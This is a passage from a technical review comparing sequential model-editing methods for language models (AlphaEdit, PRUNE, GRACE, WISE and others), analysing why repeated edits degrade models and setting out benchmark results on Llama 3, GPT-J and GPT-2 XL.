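The low locality scores partly reflect the strict scoring. On Llama 3, the memory-based editor SERAC scored only 21.6% on locality, even though it leaves the original weights alone and made no successful edits in this test. A batch-equivalent AlphaEdit scored 20.8% after 10,000 edits, with an edit success rate of 92.5%.

The two 2026 papers appear to contradict each other. Wang and colleagues prove that AlphaEdit already matches a one-time edit, while Liu and colleagues treat it as a history-term method that does not match one. The disagreement seems to come from the target values. The proof holds for whatever targets an editor used, but sequential editors normally take new targets from the current model, whereas Liu and colleagues compute keys and residuals from the original weights, much as weights rewinding does.

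Wang and colleagues found that recomputing the targets made little difference over 20 updates. Recomputing them could matter more over thousands of updates, but Liu and colleagues' own results complicate that idea. When they edited several layers that depend on one another, targets from the current model gave a success rate of 93.8% after 10,000 edits, compared with 89.7% for targets from the original model.

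That setting also falls outside their guarantee, which holds only if the keys and residuals stay fixed and the editor treats each layer independently. Rounding error is another limit. One mathematically equivalent implementation, which updates the inverse matrix step by step, had a success rate of 81.2% after 10,000 edits instead of 91.3%.

The evidence that growth causes collapse is suggestive. With a history term, MEMIT's weight norm jumped at around 6,000 edits, just as its editing scores and general ability fell. A logarithmic bound can't explain that jump, and Liu and colleagues note that near collapse the keys and residuals may grow with the weights. Growth could then compound. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing* (2026) proves that common update rules can produce exponential growth. Its remedy, rescaling to control the norm, delayed collapse more than fourfold. This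 is stronger evidence than a correlation because rescaling changes the suspected cause.

Weight growth and interference may be parts of one process, since a larger total weight change lets more leak through AlphaEdit's approximate projection.

### Why batch size matters

Liu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit failed on Llama 3 after about 2,000 single-fact edits. Suresh and Hariharan edited 100 facts at a time and got 99.25% efficacy at the same number of facts.

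In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for RLEdit, the hypernetwork editor that Fang coauthored. It withstood 20,000 edits in 200 batches, but it fails after far fewer when it edits one fact at a time.

If sequential and one-time editing were exactly equivalent in practice, batch size would make no difference, because the same facts would produce the same weights. The gap therefore points to factors the proofs leave out, such as shifting keys and targets, dependence between layers, and rounding error, which all have more chances to accumulate over 2,000 updates than over 20. The comparisons are rough, though, because the studies also differ in model version and scoring, and none of these experiments varies only the batch size.

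Claims about how many edits a method can make without damaging the model mean little without the batch size. The original AlphaEdit result of 3,000 edits without loss of general ability involved only 30 weight changes, because the edits were made in batches of 100.

### Which changes do the damage?

If only the size of a change mattered, equally large changes would do equal harm. Zhang and colleagues tested this using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent components. Each component takes the part of the input along one direction, scales it by a number called a singular value, and outputs the result along another direction. The dominant components are those with the largest singular values.

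Fang and colleagues rebuilt the feed-forward matrices of Llama 3 using only the top components, which made up 5% of the sum of the singular values. The model kept about 62.6% of its original performance on general language tasks. They then divided the components into ten groups and added random changes of the same overall size to each group in turn. Changes to the dominant input directions sharply reduced performance, while changes to the weakest ones had little effect.

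Zhang and colleagues then made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 batches. Performance declined rapidly after batch 10. By batch 20, it had almost entirely collapsed, and the dominant directions were nearly perpendicular to the originals. Their broader measure of change in the dominant components dropped sharply only after about batch 15, later than performance did, so the timing alone doesn't establish the cause.

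As a further test, they built a filter, REVIVE, that removes any part of an update that affects the dominant input or output directions. MEMIT degraded rapidly without the filter, but with it reached 83.45% efficacy on ZsRE after 10,000 edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100.

This supports the broader idea behind AlphaEdit, that edits should avoid changing the directions the model relies on. AlphaEdit finds those directions from a sample of keys, and REVIVE finds them from the weights. The two sets of directions may be largely the same if ordinary text produces keys with large components along the weights' dominant input directions.

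Ma and colleagues found that earlier edits can make later ones safer if the editor uses information from them, which is harder to fit into a simple account of accumulating interference. RLEdit and another durable editor, UltraEdit, both rescale their inputs and gradients using running averages from all the edits so far. Both collapsed without this step. With it, the second half of a sequence of edits went better when the editor had already made the first half than when it started in the middle. Ma and colleagues explain this by showing that, under certain assumptions, better averages limit the size of the updates and keep them nearly perpendicular to one another.

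## How do GRACE, WISE and PRUNE differ from AlphaEdit?

AlphaEdit sends every query through the edited weights, so the weight change must not damage old facts. PRUNE also edits the weights directly, but it limits the size of the accumulated change instead of choosing its direction. GRACE and WISE keep the original weights and check for each query whether an edit applies.

### Limiting the size of the change

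*Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the damage to a rising condition number, which is a matrix's largest singular value divided by its smallest. For example, a matrix with singular values of 10 and 2 has a condition number of 5.

Ma and colleagues consider a key k whose value v should stay the same. After an edit, the matrix usually no longer returns v for k. They prove an upper limit on how far k would have to move for the edited matrix to return v again, and this limit grows with the condition number. The keys don't actually move, so the distance measures how badly old keys and values now mismatch.

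They then edited LLaMA-2 one fact at a time with ROME, MEMIT and MEND. The condition number rose with all three, because the largest singular value kept growing while the smallest barely changed. For MEMIT, the largest singular value of the summed updates went from 7.46 after 10 edits to 23.39 after 100 and 935 after 200.

PRUNE (Perturbation Restraint on Upper Bound for Editing) shrinks the large singular values of that sum. Let σ_max be the largest singular value of the original W, and σ̂ any singular value of the summed updates. If σ̂ is greater than σ_max, PRUNE replaces it with

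σ_max + log_α(σ̂ / σ_max)

and otherwise leaves it alone. The base α sets how strongly the method shrinks large values. If σ_max were 10 and the logarithm natural, MEMIT's 935 would become about 14.5. PRUNE then rebuilds the sum with the new singular values and adds it to W. In the main experiments it does this once, after the last edit, and queries run through the resulting weights as usual.

Shrinking the large components could also erase the edits, but Ma and colleagues argue that these components mostly hold redundant overfitting. For instance, making the same edit N times would make the summed update N times as large without adding information.

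Their results partly support this. After 100 MEMIT edits to LLaMA-2, performance on four general tasks was close to zero without PRUNE and close to the original model's with it. With MEND, PRUNE preserved general ability for only about 20 edits. When they used ROME to change the definitions of concepts, efficacy after 200 edits was 35.8% with PRUNE and 10.1% without it, so most of the edits failed either way.

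A more basic weakness is that the condition number does not measure direction. Rotating all of a matrix's outputs would make nearly every stored value wrong without changing the condition number. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the unconstrained update has a singular value of 0.8, which is below W's singular value of 1. PRUNE would therefore leave the update unchanged, even though it raises the preserved key's output by 0.48.

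PRUNE did poorly in Fang and colleagues' main experiment. On Llama 3 it scored 68.25 on CounterFact efficacy, 64.75 on generalization and 49.82 on specificity, about the same as plain MEMIT. On GPT-J its ZsRE efficacy was 0.15, compared with 94.91 for MEMIT.

I wouldn't expect a correction meant to limit damage to ruin a model that works without it, so the GPT-J result suggests a problem with the implementation or settings.

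Fang and colleagues wrote their own version of PRUNE because its code was not public (a later version of the PRUNE paper links to the code). They also edited facts in batches of 100, while Ma and colleagues, who developed PRUNE, tested only single-fact edits.

Liu and colleagues tested PRUNE and three similar corrections on AlphaEdit without its history term, editing Llama 3 one fact at a time. The corrections delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits, whereas a history term keeps the model stable for thousands. Stronger corrections also made the edits less successful. Liu and colleagues cite *WikiBigEdit* (2025), by Thede, Roth and colleagues, to support the related point that editors without a history term typically degrade after a few hundred edits.

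This test may not be entirely fair to PRUNE. Liu and colleagues describe corrections that act on each update separately and, at full strength, reduce it to zero. PRUNE's original formula acts on the summed updates and never reduces a singular value below σ_max. Many small updates could each go uncorrected while their sum kept growing, which is the growth PRUNE targets. The result is therefore stronger evidence against correcting updates one by one than against the original method.

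### Storing edits outside the weights

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, start from the problem that repeated fine-tuning overfits to each new correction and makes a model forget earlier ones, along with its original training. Their method, GRACE (General Retrieval Adaptors for Continual Editing), never changes the weights. It attaches a codebook to one layer, and each entry has three parts:

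- a key, which is the vector that entered the layer when the model made the mistake
- a value, which is a replacement for the layer's output
- a radius, which sets how close a query must be to count as a match

For each query, GRACE finds the key nearest to the query's vector. If the vector lies within that key's radius, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the stored value. Otherwise, the layer runs normally and the model gives its original answer. In text-generating models, GRACE replaces the output only at the last token of the prompt.

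To add an edit, GRACE trains a value with 100 steps of gradient descent and gives the new entry a default radius. If the new key is too close to an existing key with the same answer, GRACE widens that key's radius instead. If the answers differ, it sets both radii to half the distance between the keys.

Hartvigsen and colleagues used GRACE to edit GPT-2 XL, making 1,392 corrections to false statements in biographies written by a language model. GPT-2 XL's perplexity on ordinary web text was 15.98 before editing and 15.84 afterwards, while ROME raised it to 30.28. GRACE's codebook had 1,341 entries after these edits because each correction had its own answer. After 1,000 ZsRE edits to a small T5 model, it had only 137.

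The radius involves a compromise. A larger one catches more paraphrases but also more unrelated prompts. Fang and colleagues' comparison on Llama 3 suggests that GRACE handles paraphrases badly:

| Editor | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact specificity | ZsRE efficacy | ZsRE generalization | ZsRE specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.85 | 10.58 | 89.48 | 36.99 | 36.34 | 31.89 |
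| GRACE | 96.72 | 50.14 | 72.23 | 93.58 | 1.03 | 31.86 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.90 | 94.22 | 67.88 | 94.47 | 91.13 | 32.55 |

Some of GRACE's scores are hard to reconcile with how it works. If paraphrases missed every key, the model would answer them as it did before editing, and generalization would be near 10.58 on CounterFact and 36.34 on ZsRE. GRACE's scores of 50.14 and 1.03 are closer to what noise would produce. Its specificity on CounterFact should also have stayed near 89.48. The radii were probably too wide, so that similarly worded prompts about other subjects triggered the wrong entries. The unrelated ZsRE questions, which are worded differently, kept their original score.

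AlphaEdit has an advantage with paraphrases because it takes its key from the subject's last token. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) measured such keys in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Keys for different phrasings of the same fact had a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.92 (1 means the same direction), while keys for different subjects were nearly perpendicular, at about 0.04 in one comparison. A paraphrase that names the same subject therefore gets most of the edit's effect. GRACE replaces the vector at the end of the prompt, and that vector probably depends more on the wording.

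Fang and colleagues consider GRACE's higher specificity an acceptable trade-off because memory-based methods use extra storage to preserve old knowledge. But GRACE needs little storage. Each entry for Llama 3 consists mainly of two vectors of 4,096 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes at 32-bit precision. GRACE would need about 25,000 entries to take up as much space as AlphaEdit's projection matrix for one layer. However, AlphaEdit needs this matrix only while editing, not while answering queries.

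### Editing a copy of the weights

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *WISE* that direct weight edits conflict with old knowledge and with one another, while a codebook memorizes particular queries and fails to generalize. WISE copies the output matrix W of one feed-forward network, in a middle-to-late layer such as layer 27, and edits only the copy, W′.

For each query, WISE calculates how much the edits would change that layer's output:

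‖(W′ − W)k‖

where k is the vector entering the output matrix. If the result is above a threshold, the query goes through W′, and otherwise it goes through W. AlphaEdit tries to make the same quantity zero for preserved keys. WISE can afford small changes there, because a query below the threshold gets exactly its old output.

WISE trains its routing while editing W′, using a penalty that pushes the score above one limit for edited prompts and below another for a sample of unrelated prompts, with a minimum gap between the two groups' scores. The threshold is the lowest score among the edits so far, so a single edit with a low score can let more unrelated queries through to W′.

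Edits can also interfere with each other within W′. To reduce this, WISE divides the edits into groups and gives each group its own copy of the matrix and a random subset of weights to change. It then merges the copies with Ties-Merge, an existing technique that handles conflicts where the subsets overlap. If each subset contains a fraction ρ of the weights, any two subsets share about ρ² of all the weights, so two 20% subsets share about 4%.

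Edits to separate subsets of weights can still interfere with each other, although Wang and colleagues say the separation keeps the groups from conflicting. Suppose a matrix has two entries, and one edit may change only the first while another may change only the second. The first edit's key is (0.6, 0.8), the second's is (0.96, 0.28), and each edit must raise its key's output by 0.8. The changes are (1.33, 0) and (0, 2.86). Added together, they raise the first key's output by 3.09 instead of 0.8, because that output depends on both entries. The effect should be much weaker in a large matrix with nearly perpendicular keys, but using random subsets of weights does not remove it.

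Wang and colleagues compared WISE with GRACE on LLaMA-2, using ZsRE. The scores are percentages:

| Edits | GRACE efficacy | GRACE generalization | WISE efficacy | WISE generalization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99 | 36 | 98 | 92 |
| 10 | 96 | 16 | 94 | 88 |
| 100 | 96 | 15 | 90 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 93 | 8 | 77 | 72 |

GRACE and WISE both scored 100% on specificity throughout. WISE generalized far better, but it lost about a fifth of its efficacy by 1,000 edits. Moving the edits to a copy therefore protected the old facts better than it protected earlier edits. GRACE's falling generalization again suggests that paraphrases increasingly matched the wrong entries, since the score would have stayed steady if they had simply matched none.

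### Longer runs and repeated subjects

Fang and colleagues mention WISE as related work but did not include it in their comparisons. Liu and colleagues later compared it with GRACE and their batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit after 10,000 CounterFact edits. They again used strict scoring:

| Model | Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | GRACE | 100.0 | 13.8 | 21.6 |
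| | WISE | 97.2 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| | Batch-equivalent AlphaEdit | 92.5 | 71.4 | 20.8 |
| GPT-J | GRACE | 96.1 | 5.1 | 12.0 |
| | WISE | 80.0 | 46.7 | 11.0 |
| | Batch-equivalent AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 61.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | GRACE | 98.7 | 7.5 | 10.6 |
| | WISE | 68.9 | 25.0 | 9.5 |
| | Batch-equivalent AlphaEdit | 90.2 | 59.4 | 9.2 |

The modified AlphaEdit generalized best on all three models. But Fang's original version failed on Llama 3 after about 2,000 single-fact edits, and both GRACE and WISE lasted longer in this setting.

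On CounterFact, WISE's specificity on Llama 3 was about a quarter lower than GRACE's, although WISE had perfect scores on ZsRE. WISE's router probably sent many of CounterFact's questions about similar subjects to the edited copy.

Liu and colleagues also tested IKE, which leaves the model unchanged and puts example edits in the prompt. On Llama 3 it scored 100% on efficacy, 21.1% on specificity and 51.2% on generalization to paraphrases, where it did better than GRACE or WISE. At inference it took 1.28 seconds per edit, compared with 0.32 for the modified AlphaEdit. Its efficacy fell to 61% on GPT-2 XL, which is worse at learning from examples in a prompt.

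Liu, Si and colleagues studied a different problem, making several edits to the same subject, and tested whether models could use the new facts when following instructions. Their method, RoSE, replaces MEMIT's preservation term with a plain size penalty and trains each target value on several phrasings. On Qwen2.5, RoSE outperformed AlphaEdit, WISE and GRACE throughout sequences of up to 40 edits. On Llama 3.1, it outperformed them through 20 edits, but its overall score then fell from 67.3% to 59.2% at 40 edits.

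They argue that AlphaEdit's projection is redundant because keys for different subjects are already nearly perpendicular. The projection may be redundant for a few edits. In small batches on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, specificity was 64.8% for RoSE and 65.0% for AlphaEdit. But small overlaps can add up, and forty edits are too few to test this. If each edit moved an unrelated output by 0.04 units in a random direction, 10,000 edits would typically move it by about 4 units.

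The table below compares the four methods, with storage calculated for Llama 3 at 32-bit precision.

| Method | Assumed cause of damage | Remedy | Extra storage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEdit | New facts interfere with preserved ones | Project changes away from preserved keys and penalize changes to earlier edits | About 1.6 GB per edited layer, only while editing | Small leaks accumulate over many updates |
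| PRUNE | The condition number rises | Shrink the large singular values of the summed updates | About 0.2 GB per edited matrix, only while editing | Ignores the direction of the change |
| GRACE | Repeated fine-tuning overfits and forgets | Keep the weights and store replacement vectors in a codebook | About 33 KB per entry | Paraphrases often fail to retrieve the edit |
| WISE | Edits conflict with old knowledge and one another | Edit a copy of one matrix and route queries between the two | About 0.2 GB after merging | Loses earlier edits and can misroute similar queries |
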